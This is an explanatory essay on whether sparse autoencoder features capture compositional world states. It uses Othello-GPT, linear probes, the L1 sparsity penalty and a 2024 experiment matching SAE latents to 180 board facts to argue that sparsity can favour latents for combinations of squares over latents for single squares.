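# Whether sparse autoencoder features capture compositional world states

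## Sparse autoencoders, and a model that tracks a board it never sees

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector of numbers from inside a larger network and rebuilds it as a sum of a few entries from a long list, called the dictionary. The idea goes back to sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in neuroscience in 1996. Bricken and colleagues and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues applied it to language models in 2023. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for something a person can name, such as French text or a knight on f3, so that they can tell what a network represents by looking at which entries are active.

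But some of what networks represent is more than a set of topics. A model given a list of moves in a game may represent the resulting position. That position has structure because it depends on what each square contains, and swapping the contents of two squares usually produces a different position. The situation that an input describes or implies is its world state. Researchers disagree about whether a dictionary of separate entries captures the structure of a world state or only some of the information in it. Board games are useful for studying this question because a program can compute the true position after every move.

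### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. A layer with 512 activations maps each input to a point in 512-dimensional space. The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a game) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Each component adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Most sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream.

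A single number in the residual stream rarely means much by itself. The usual working assumption is that meanings are directions: somewhere in the space there is a direction for "this text is in French", and the activation lies further along it when the text is French. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write this linear representation hypothesis as

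h(x) ≈ Σ_j ρ_j(x) w_j

where h(x) is the activation on input x, ρ_j(x) is the value of property j (say, 1 if the text is French and 0 if not), and w_j is the direction for that property. Properties of this kind go by the name of features.

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may have a use for many more features than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks get around this limit by letting feature directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up other features that overlap with it.

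Shi and colleagues work through a small case in which two features share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, so that the activation is h = f_1 − f_2. When only the first feature is on, h is 1, and when only the second is on, h is −1. A readout that takes the positive part of h for the first feature and the negative part for the second is right unless both are on. In that case they cancel and h is 0, just as it is when neither is on. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², which is tiny when p is small. A purely linear readout does much worse, explaining only half the variance of each feature however rare the features are. Three features fit into a plane in the same way, at 120 degrees to one another. Any one of them alone can be recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero.

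So superposition pays when few features are on at once. It also explains why looking at individual neurons is often fruitless, because with more features than neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, the pigeonhole principle rules out one neuron per feature. (The converse does not hold. Turn two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees and both neurons respond to both features, though nothing overlaps.)

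### What the autoencoder does

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing without knowing in advance what went in. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, whose board-game SAEs follow the common design, write the approximation as

x ≈ Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + b

Here x is an activation of the larger network. Each i is one latent, that is, one entry in the dictionary. The number f_i(x), which is zero or positive, says how strongly the latent is on; d_i is its direction, a vector of length 1 in the same space as x; and b is a constant offset. Two steps produce the approximation x̂. The encoder computes the latent activations,

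f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

and the decoder turns them back into an activation,

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The matrix W_e has one row per latent. The encoder subtracts the offset b_d from x, takes the dot product of the result with each row, and adds the corresponding bias from b_e. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is off unless its dot product exceeds a threshold. The columns of W_d are the directions d_i, and b_d is the b of the first equation. Dictionaries have many more latents than the activations have dimensions. Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 latents for activations of 512 numbers.

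Training needs no labels. It adjusts the matrices and biases to bring x̂ close to x, while a penalty on latent activity keeps most latents at zero on any one input. In the standard design, this is an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations. Here "latent" refers to a unit of the SAE and "feature" to something in the larger network, because whether the two coincide is in dispute.

Three measurements describe how well an SAE does on its own terms. L0 is the average number of latents that are on for one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Variance explained measures how closely x̂ matches x. Loss recovered measures what the mismatch costs the larger network: one runs that network with x̂ in place of x and computes

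loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

where H_orig is the network's ordinary prediction loss, H_SAE the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H_zero the loss when zeros replace the activation altogether. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2, zeros push it up to 6, and the reconstruction gives 2.4. Then the loss recovered is 3.6/4, or 90 per cent.

Anyone can compute these figures for any network without knowing what it represents, but the figures therefore do not test whether an SAE has found the right features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another design matched 99.9 per cent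 of them in the same setting, so the failure is avoidable. Detecting it requires a network for which somebody already knows the right features, because reconstruction alone does not reveal it.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. The four centre squares start with two discs of each colour, and Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap one or more opposing discs between itself and another of the player's discs, in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

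The flipping makes the game useful for research. You can read which squares are occupied directly from the list of moves, but you have to work out who holds them, since a disc may change hands several times after it is placed. You need to know that to determine which moves are legal.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue Othello games. It has 8 layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board, the rules or which squares are adjacent. On games outside the training set, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorisation cannot account for this, because the error rate rose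 only to 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability that the model puts on illegal moves, and found that it grows as the game goes on and reaches about 7 per cent near the end.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the model computes the board on the way to its prediction. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which score each answer with a weighted sum of the activations and pick the highest, never had error rates below 20 per cent. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine the activations nonlinearly, reduced the error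 to 1.7 per cent. The same probes on an untrained copy of the model stayed above 25 per cent, so the probes were not computing the board state themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Earlier linear probes did poorly because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent at best to 99.6 per cent. Black is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is, so a probe for "black" has to read the "mine" direction one way on odd turns and the opposite way on even ones. A probe needs a hidden layer to make that switch, because a weighted sum can't. With the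 same model and training data, the board that had seemed "essentially nonlinear" was linear under the new labels. When a method fails to find a feature, the choice of labels may be the reason.

Because probes show only correlation, both groups also changed the activations and measured the effect on the model's predicted moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output matched a board with one square altered, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on that board. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the change and 0.12 with it, and the method worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream. The model then predicted moves as though the disc on that square had been flipped, with 0.10 errors on average. They also found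 that, from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven different language models trained on the game also learn the board's layout.

In the linear result, each square has three scores, one for each possible content. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, and its weights make up one direction. The 64 squares therefore need 64 × 3 = 192 directions, the count given in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026). A few of these are never used, because the centre squares are never empty. Since 192 is well under 512, representing the board alone does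 not require superposition, although the model also represents other things, including which discs the last move flipped. A dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than enough latents for one per combination of square and content.

A readable board does not guarantee a sound model of the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models' predictions directly. Two openings that lead to the same board must allow the same continuations, while openings that lead to different boards must at some point allow different ones. Othello-GPT trained on random games passed, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on treating equal boards alike. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on human championship games scored 0.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the championship model's moves with other legal ones, only 5 per cent of its games stayed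 legal to the end, against 97 per cent for the model trained on random games. They say that existing tests rate the two models as similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. The best nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues had an error of 9.4 per cent on the championship model and 1.7 per cent on the other, though even the higher error was far better than on an untrained network. A clearer example is a model of taxi routes in Manhattan, trained on random walks. A linear probe could read the current intersection from it 99 per cent of the time, but the model gave matching continuations for only half of the states that two different routes had reached. The scores depend on a cutoff for what counts as a move the model allows, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test with adversarial sequences that avoids such thresholds. The result for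 the random-game model is still good news for SAE research, because that model is the usual test subject and its board is both readable and, by a demanding standard, coherent.

### Parts, combinations and three questions

The Othello board is a compositional state. Its parts recur, so "C4 is mine" can be true in many positions and means the same thing in each. Its contents are also tied to particular squares, which is called binding, so the number of discs each player has does not determine the position. New positions need no new parts, because the same 192 facts, one for each of three possible contents on each of 64 squares, are enough to describe all 3^64 (about 3 × 10^30) ways to fill the board, only some of which legal play can reach.

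A dictionary can describe such a state in very different ways. Take two squares, C4 and C5, each of which can be mine, theirs or empty. A part code has six latents, one for each elementary fact, and two are on at any time. If C4 is mine and C5 is empty, the reconstruction is the direction for "C4 is mine" plus the direction for "C5 is empty" plus the offset. A conjunction code has nine latents, one for each combination, and only one is on at any time. Its direction for "C4 is mine and C5 is empty" is the sum of the two part-code directions, scaled to length 1.

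The part code and the conjunction code reconstruct the activation equally well, so no measure of reconstruction can distinguish them, and neither can loss recovered. But a full part code for ten squares needs 30 latents, while a full conjunction code needs 59,049. The codes also differ on combinations missing from the SAE's training data. If C4 was never mine while C5 was empty in that data, a part code can still describe the pair because it has a latent for each part, whereas a conjunction code has no latent for it. Real dictionaries could mix latents for single facts with latents for combinations of a few squares.

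Whether an SAE captures a compositional world state is three questions that can have different answers: whether the latents contain the information about the state, whether one latent matches one part, and whether the dictionary shows how the parts are combined.

One can test whether the latents contain the board state by trying to read it from their activations with a fixed rule. Both codes in the example pass this test. With the conjunction code, for instance, C4 is mine whenever any of three latents is on. An SAE fails only if its reconstruction omits the board or captures it imprecisely, which could happen if the board accounts for little of the variance in the model's activations.

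Matching one latent to one part is a stricter requirement, and only the part code meets it. Whenever the latent for "C4 is mine and C5 is empty" is on, C4 is mine, but the latent stays off in every position where C4 is mine and C5 holds a disc. It is therefore a poor detector for "C4 is mine", even though the dictionary as a whole has lost no information. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction for features in general, noting that a decoder may recover a feature's value accurately while the direction that produced it remains unidentified.

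Even a perfect part code doesn't specify how the parts combine, because its 192 latents form a flat list. "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" assign the same state to different squares, and "C4 is mine" and "C4 is empty" assign incompatible states to the same square, but in the list they are just separate entries. Lee and colleagues argue that linear directions in general have this problem, since a "bag" of them has no relational structure. A reader who knows Othello supplies the structure from the labels. For the dictionary itself to show it, there would have to be a pattern in the angles between the latents' directions, or in which latents activate together. The training objective includes only reconstruction error and latent activity, so it has no term that rewards such a pattern.

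## Why a sparsity penalty can prefer combinations to parts

Standard SAE training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations x:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, whose positive weight λ the researcher chooses before training. A part code and a conjunction code can reconstruct a board equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty. For a board, the conjunction code usually has the lower penalty, which follows almost directly from Pythagoras' theorem.

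The penalty uses the sum of activations, which changes smoothly, as a substitute for the count, L0. The count does not change when an activation moves slightly, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Finding the best solution under an exact limit on the count is also NP-hard, as Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) point out in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. The sum works as a penalty only if every direction d_i has length 1. Otherwise, training could halve the activations and double the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

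### What λ costs

When λ is close to zero, activating another latent adds almost no penalty, so reconstructions are accurate and L0 is high. As λ rises, the penalty exceeds the reduction in reconstruction error for more latents, so L0 falls and the error grows. Researchers train a series of SAEs with different values of λ and plot L0 against variance explained to show the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. They usually compare two designs by which one reconstructs better at the same L0.

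The penalty also distorts the latents that stay on. Take a feature of strength a and a latent that points exactly along it. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = a − λ/2

The latent therefore falls short by λ/2 however strong the feature is, and a feature weaker than λ/2 gets no activation at all. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, one of strength 0.3 comes out as 0.2, and one of strength 0.08 disappears. This is shrinkage. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, and then the shortfall is λ.)

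Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, gave essentially this derivation and measured the effect in Pythia-70m, a small language model. On five of its six layers, the reconstructions averaged 84 to 89 per cent of the length of the original activations. Wright and Sharkey then gave each latent a scaling factor and retrained the decoder without the penalty, keeping the choice of active latents the same. This closed about 24 per cent of the gap in predictive performance between the original model and the model running on reconstructions, so shrinkage probably explains only a minority of the damage. The derivation also implies that a feature's frequency doesn't affect its shrinkage, but in Pythia the two were clearly related. Later designs avoid shrinkage in other ways. The Gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separate the choice of which latents are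 on from the estimate of their strength, and TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

### Low L0 as a stand-in for interpretability

Researchers have decent reasons to want a low L0. Superposition works only if few features are on at once, so describing an activation in the network's own features should take only a few of them. A person can also read through 20 active latents but hardly 2,000. Some limit is necessary because, without one, an SAE with two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, can copy any activation exactly and reveal nothing about it.

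Although these are reasons to expect the right dictionary to be sparse, the sparsest dictionary may not be the right one. Chaudhry and colleagues observe that in classical signal recovery the sparsity level is an unknown property of the data, whereas interpretability researchers usually choose it themselves.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested what happens when L0 is set too low or too high. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, all at right angles to one another in a 100-dimensional space, with random correlations between the features. On average, 11 features were on at once. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which let the researcher set the average L0 directly. With L0 at 11, the SAE found the true features exactly. With L0 at 5, every latent also contained a little of each feature that tends to occur with its own feature, and a negative amount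 of each feature that tends not to. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and held it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the contaminated latents reached 2.73. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one. Anyone choosing between the two from a frontier plot would therefore reject the correct dictionary. In a smaller version with five features, they started the SAE at the correct solution and set L0 slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2. Training still moved it away, so a bad starting point does not explain the result. Their claim that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0 is less secure, because it relies on an indirect measure in language models, whose true features are unknown.

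Listing the parts of a 64-square board takes 64 entries, one for the contents of each square, so an SAE held to an L0 of 20 has to represent the board some other way.

### An idealised board

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose an activation contains only a board. Each of the 64 squares contributes one of three vectors, for mine, yours or empty. All 192 vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. A part code has one latent per vector. In any position, 64 latents are on, each with a value of 1, so L0 and L1 are both 64.

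The board can also be divided into 32 pairs of squares. Each pair has nine possible fillings, so a dictionary with one latent per filling has 32 × 9 = 288 latents. If C4 is mine and C5 is empty, their pair contributes the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, which has length √2, or about 1.41. One latent pointing in the direction of that sum reconstructs it with an activation of 1.41, while the part code needs two activations of 1, which total 2. Over the whole board, using pairs reduces L0 to 32 and L1 to 45.3.

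Blocks of m squares need (64/m) × 3^m latents. One latent per block is on, with an activation of √m, so L0 is 64/m and L1 is 64/√m.

| Squares per block | Latents | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (part code) | 192 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 52,488 | 8 | 22.6 |

All four codes can reconstruct the activation exactly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is lower for larger blocks. Changing λ does not change this order, because it scales every penalty by the same factor. The penalty also shrinks each active latent by λ/2, so the code with the fewest active latents has the smallest reconstruction error. With λ = 0.5, the squared error from shrinkage is 4 for the part code, 2 for pairs and 1 for blocks of four, out of a total squared length of 64. At the same λ, a code with larger blocks is therefore both sparser and more accurate, and looks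 better on a frontier plot.

None of this would matter if the encoder were unable to compute a conjunction, since each latent has only a weighted sum and a threshold to work with. But that is enough. For one filling of a block, put a weight of √m on each of the m directions that make up the filling, and set the bias to −√m(m − 1). If k of the squares match the filling, the activation is

f = ReLU(√m·k − √m(m − 1)) = √m · ReLU(k − m + 1)

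This is √m when all m squares match and 0 otherwise, so the bias makes the latent act as an AND gate. For a pair, one match gives √2 − √2 = 0 and two matches give 2√2 − √2 = √2, which is exactly the value needed for the reconstruction.

### Where the idealised case breaks down

Larger blocks soon require many more latents. Representing two squares as a pair rather than as separate parts takes 9 latents instead of 6 and reduces L1 by 0.59. Joining two pairs into a block of four takes 81 latents instead of 18 and reduces L1 by 0.83. Joining two blocks of four takes 6,561 instead of 162 and reduces it by 1.17. A dictionary of 4,096 latents could cover the board in blocks of four or five squares but not in blocks of eight, and one with only 192 latents could not include any pairs without losing parts elsewhere.

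Latents for larger blocks are also on less often. If the squares are independent and the three contents equally likely, the latent for one filling of a block of four is on in one position out of 81, and for a block of eight in one out of 6,561. Rare latents get few training examples, and some may get none that produce a gradient. ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent whose weighted sum is negative on every input receives no gradient and stays off permanently. Researchers call this a dead latent.

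However, the contents of real squares are correlated, which reduces the number of latents needed to represent combinations. If two squares nearly always have the same content, three latents can represent the pair in most positions, and each is often active. Neighbouring squares should be far from independent, because an Othello move flips whole lines of discs at once.

The calculation also assumes that training finds the code with the lowest loss. For a fixed dictionary, the best activations under an L1 penalty are the solution to the lasso problem, which software normally solves iteratively. An SAE's encoder has to compute them in one step. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this is hardest when the dictionary's directions overlap, because a small change in the activation can then change which set of latents is best. They tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions.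 All the designs they tried did reasonably well when the directions shared no component, but when the directions shared a large one, a TopK SAE lost over 95 per cent of its latents at typical sparsity levels.

Conjunction latents overlap when they share parts. On the idealised board, the latents for "C4 is mine and C5 is empty" and "C4 is mine and C5 is mine" have a cosine of ½, and those for two fillings of a block of four that differ in one square have a cosine of ¾. The latents of a part code are all perpendicular. Parts may therefore be easier to learn, even where the loss favours combinations.

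The kind of sparsity limit also matters. For a TopK SAE with K = 64, the part code and the pair code are equally good on the idealised board, since both are exact and TopK does not penalise the size of the activations. With K = 32, only the pair code is exact, and the part code must leave out half the squares. An L1 penalty favours the pairs in both cases.

Coding combinations does not always reduce the number of active latents either. It does on a board because each square has exactly one content. But suppose there are two groups of nine features, with three features from each group on at a time. A part code has 18 latents, and 6 are on. A code with one latent for every pair across the groups has 81 latents, and 9 are on because nine pairs are present at once. L0 therefore rises from 6 to 9, but L1 falls from 6 to about 4.2 because each active latent has an activation of about 0.47 instead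 of 1. An L1 penalty would favour the pair code here, even though an L0 penalty would favour the part code.

### Experiments with known parts

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that the L1 penalty may produce latents for common combinations of features, and that less common features may not get their own latents. Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this in nearly the simplest possible case. Each example in their data had one feature from each of two groups, x₁ or x₂ and y₁ or y₂, like a colour and a shape, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network compressed the four inputs into two dimensions and learned to put x₁ opposite x₂ on one axis and y₁ opposite y₂ on the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations, with five values of λ between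 0.01 and 1 and five learning rates. In this plane, latents for single features lie along the axes and latents for pairs lie along the diagonals.

In the first examples, the two features always had the same strength. Of five SAEs trained with one choice of settings, only one learned any true feature, and the rest of the latents were off the axes. When the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the SAEs learned almost perfect pairs at nearly every setting. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low λ learned the single features, but other runs reached a lower loss with pairs.

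A reader of the post objected that the equal-strength data lies entirely on the diagonals. An example of strength A has an L1 penalty of 2A along the axes and √2·A along a diagonal (the same reduction as for a pair of squares), so the pairs are the real axes of the data and the SAE was right to find them. Anders conceded this. The objection is weaker for the data with independent strengths. The reader called the diagonals the principal directions there too, but a uniformly filled square has the same variance in every direction. The L1 penalty is a better explanation. For a point (x, y), it is x + y along the axes and √2 times the larger of x and y along the diagonals. Averaged over the data, that comes to 1 for the axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, and this 6 per cent reduction was apparently enough for the SAE to prefer the diagonals.

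Anders and colleagues also tested data in which 75 per cent of the examples contained a single feature. By the same arithmetic, the axes should now have a lower average penalty than the combinations, 0.63 against 0.77, and this should hold once single features make up about 22 per cent of the examples. The SAEs did find true features more often, but not reliably, and neither λ nor the learning rate showed a consistent trend. Here the loss favours the parts, so the failure seems to lie in training. Till made a similar comment about the equal-strength runs, many of which also missed the lowest-loss solution. A board resembles the data without single-feature examples, because every square always has a content and so no part ever appears alone.

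The experiment with two dimensions and four features is very small, and a much larger one produced neither parts nor combinations. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a test that a research agenda on superposition had specified in advance. The test uses 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with about eight on at once when there is no nesting. Some features come in nested pairs, in which the child can be on only when the parent is. The agenda includes a proof that, for a single nested pair, a dictionary that merges the two features has the lowest loss. If the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, an example with both on has a sparsity penalty of 2 when each feature has its own latent. The penalty falls to 1.41 when one latent represents the parent and the other represents the diagonal between parent and child. Since the child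 never occurs alone, the dictionary does not need a separate latent for it.

Plascencia counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine of at least 0.95 with it, and looked for SAEs that recovered all 256 features or had a latent that merged two. Neither kind appeared in 200 runs, or in 3,300 faster runs that used a different optimiser and covered the agenda's whole grid of values for λ, the share of nested pairs and the dictionary size. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, and the share of active latents was 10 to 28 times what it should have been. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. At the most promising setting, twice as much training changed almost nothing. Using 512 latents instead of 256 helped most, but still recovered only 3.6 per cent of the features.

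This is a reason not to read too much into calculations like the one for the idealised board, because training need not reach the code with the lowest loss. The test was hard, though, because it had four times as many features as dimensions and used plain L1 SAEs without the usual remedies for dead latents. Plascencia also notes that the theorem about merging concerns ideal activations for two features, which a one-step encoder for 256 features may be unable to produce. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs recovered all the features when these were perpendicular. The board in Othello-GPT needs only 192 directions in 512 dimensions, so in that respect it is closer to the easy case.

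### Bigger dictionaries

If an SAE gives combinations their own latents when it has latents to spare, larger dictionaries should contain more of these combination latents. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses this idea in a philosophical argument about holism, the view that words mean what they do because of their relations to other words. SAEs seem to support a rival view, on which the meaning of "king" is a sum of basic features such as royal and masculine. Grindrod, who calls sparsity "an imperfect proxy for meaning", replies that the latents of large SAEs are poor candidates for basic features. A small SAE might have latents for circle, square, red, blue and green, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE can have six latents, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. Adding a single latent has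 halved L0. Grindrod adds that published dictionaries for language models have grown from 4,096 latents to 34 million, far more than there are words, so nothing in training pushes such a large SAE towards basic features.

Grindrod's argument about incentives agrees with the block calculation, but his evidence from real dictionaries is weaker. He lists 25 latents drawn at random from SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2b, with labels such as "references to air conditioning systems" and "terms related to sports injuries and their consequences". These are specific, but a specific latent is not necessarily a combination. "Sports injuries" looks like sport plus injury, while air conditioning may be as basic to the model as salt, which is also on the list. We can't tell from the labels alone which latents are combinations. It would help to test whether latents from a large dictionary break down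 into latents from a smaller one trained on the same activations. Grindrod cites work of this kind but considers it preliminary. Other researchers do treat combination as a recognised fault. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside feature splitting and absorption, and *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024) traces absorption to the same pressure for sparsity when features occur together.

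### When the combination is real

A conjunction latent is a mistake only if the rest of the network works with the parts. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, illustrates this with objects that are blue or red and square or round. Four latents, one for each kind of object, give an L0 of 1, while separate latents for colours and shapes give an L0 of 2, so an SAE will tend to learn the four. If later layers use colour and shape independently, the parts are the features of the model, and the four latents are only features of the activations, a compact description of the data. But if later layers respond specifically to blue squares, the combination is the right unit. The activations at a single layer can be identical in both cases, so an SAE trained on them cannot distinguish the two, whatever its L0.

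A combination that turns up often may therefore be something the network uses. In Othello, a player may place a disc on B4 if B4 is empty, C4 holds an opponent's disc and D4 holds the player's own, so a model that predicts legal moves has to compute such combinations somewhere. If it stores the result, the activation will contain a component that appears only when all three facts hold, in addition to the sum of their three directions, and removing that component should make the model less likely to predict B4. The idealised board has no such component, yet the loss still favours the blocks, so finding a conjunction latent in an SAE is not by itself evidence that the model computes the conjunction. There is independent evidence that the model uses the parts, since Nanda and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's predicted moves by adding the direction for a single square. A dictionary containing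 only combinations would lack units that this model is known to use.

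## The search for 180 board features in Othello-GPT

In March 2024 Robert Huben trained an SAE on a copy of Othello-GPT to test how many elementary facts about the board it would find by itself. He compared its latents with 180 facts, such as "C4 is mine", that linear probes could read from the same model. Only 9 of the facts had a latent that detected them well, and all 9 concerned whether a square was empty. After other researchers criticised the set-up, he switched to a different layer and untied the SAE's weights, which raised the count to 33 of the 180.

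### How the test worked

Huben did not have Li and colleagues' original model, so he trained his own with the same architecture. He used only 640,000 games, each seen twice, instead of 20 million. His model had an error rate of 5 per cent in predicting legal moves, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original.

He then trained a linear probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 6, using 100,000 games, to classify the square as mine, theirs or empty. The probes were wrong 10 per cent of the time, far more often than Nanda and colleagues' probes on the original model.

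A latent gives one number per position and a probe gives three, so Huben needed a measure that works for both. He chose the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a random position where the fact is true scores higher than a random position where it is false, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. To score "C4 is mine" with a probe, he subtracted the average of the other two outputs from the output for "mine", since only the differences between the three outputs affect the answer. Of the 192 probe directions, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9. The other 12 belonged to the four centre squares, which have discs on them from the start. Huben also used 0.9 as the threshold for latents, and admitted that it was partly arbitrary.

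It is a hard threshold for any latent that stands for a combination. Take a latent that is on only when C4 is mine and C5 is empty, and suppose that the three contents of C5 are equally likely whatever is on C4. The latent is then on in a third of the positions where C4 is mine, and in none of the others. Its AUROC for "C4 is mine" is

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ ≈ 0.67

More generally, a latent with no false positives has an AUROC of (1 + r)/2, where r is the share of true positions in which it is on, so r must be at least 0.8 for it to pass. A dictionary made up only of such pairs would contain the whole board and score 0 out of 180, so Huben's count doesn't show how much of the board his dictionary contains.

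The SAE had 1,024 latents, an L1 penalty and tied weights, meaning that the encoder and decoder use the same vector for each latent. He trained it on 100,000 games, four times over, and chose the penalty weight to balance unexplained variance against the number of active latents. On average, 122 latents were active at once, and 17 per cent of the variance remained unexplained. Only 0.2 per cent of the latents were dead, too few to explain the result.

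Huben considered an L0 of 122 acceptable because a perfect part code would have 64 active latents, leaving others to represent everything else.

### What the latents detected

The latent that best detected which player held a square, rather than whether the square was occupied, had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner square. The best latent for a non-corner square had an AUROC of 0.83. Huben also looked for latents that detect legal moves, which seemed likely to exist because the model's task is to predict legal moves and there are only 60 squares to play on. Several scored well, but closer inspection showed that some of them detected empty squares instead. A move is legal only on an empty square, so a latent that detects empty squares scores well for legality without representing it.

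Huben trained the SAE ten times to test whether chance determined which board features it found. The runs used the same training games and differed only in starting weights and data order. The successes kept occurring on the same squares, the corners and the ring of 12 around the centre. Only corner squares had a latent above 0.9 for "mine" or "theirs" in any run.

These facts take the least computation. A square outside the centre is empty if its token does not appear in the list of moves, and no flip can change that. A corner disc can't be flipped either, because no line has a square on both sides of a corner. Its owner is the player who placed it, and unless a turn was missed, the model can work out who that was from whether the move came an odd or even number of turns ago. The owner of an ordinary interior square depends on flips along four lines. Squares next to the centre have a further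 advantage, since play starts there and they affect early on which other moves are legal.

Huben also found the latent whose direction was closest to each probe direction, and judged the matches fairly good but not exact. He thought a cosine of 0.6 was enough for an almost perfect detector. That is far above chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.035, according to Cao and colleagues. But on the idealised board of perpendicular parts, a latent for a pair of squares has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its parts, and a latent for three squares has a cosine of 0.58. Latents for small combinations would therefore also give cosines of around 0.6, even though they are poor detectors of their parts.

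Some of Huben's latents had directions close to a probe's but were poor detectors. The clearest example activated when F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly when E2 to E6 did. He could interpret it only by looking at the boards that activated it most. He could not examine most of the 1,024 latents this way, so nobody knows how many of them represent groups of squares.

### Objections to the set-up

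The model's weakness probably doesn't explain why the SAE missed most of the board. The probes read all 180 facts from that same model, so the information was there in linear form. Andy Arditi and others in a research group led by Neel Nanda had also trained SAEs on a better model, Li and colleagues' original Othello-GPT, at layer 6, using several SAE sizes and L1 penalties. They described their results as extremely similar to Huben's and saw no need to write them up. Without their counts we can't tell how close the agreement was, but an SAE can evidently miss most of the board even when the model's error rate is below 5 per cent.

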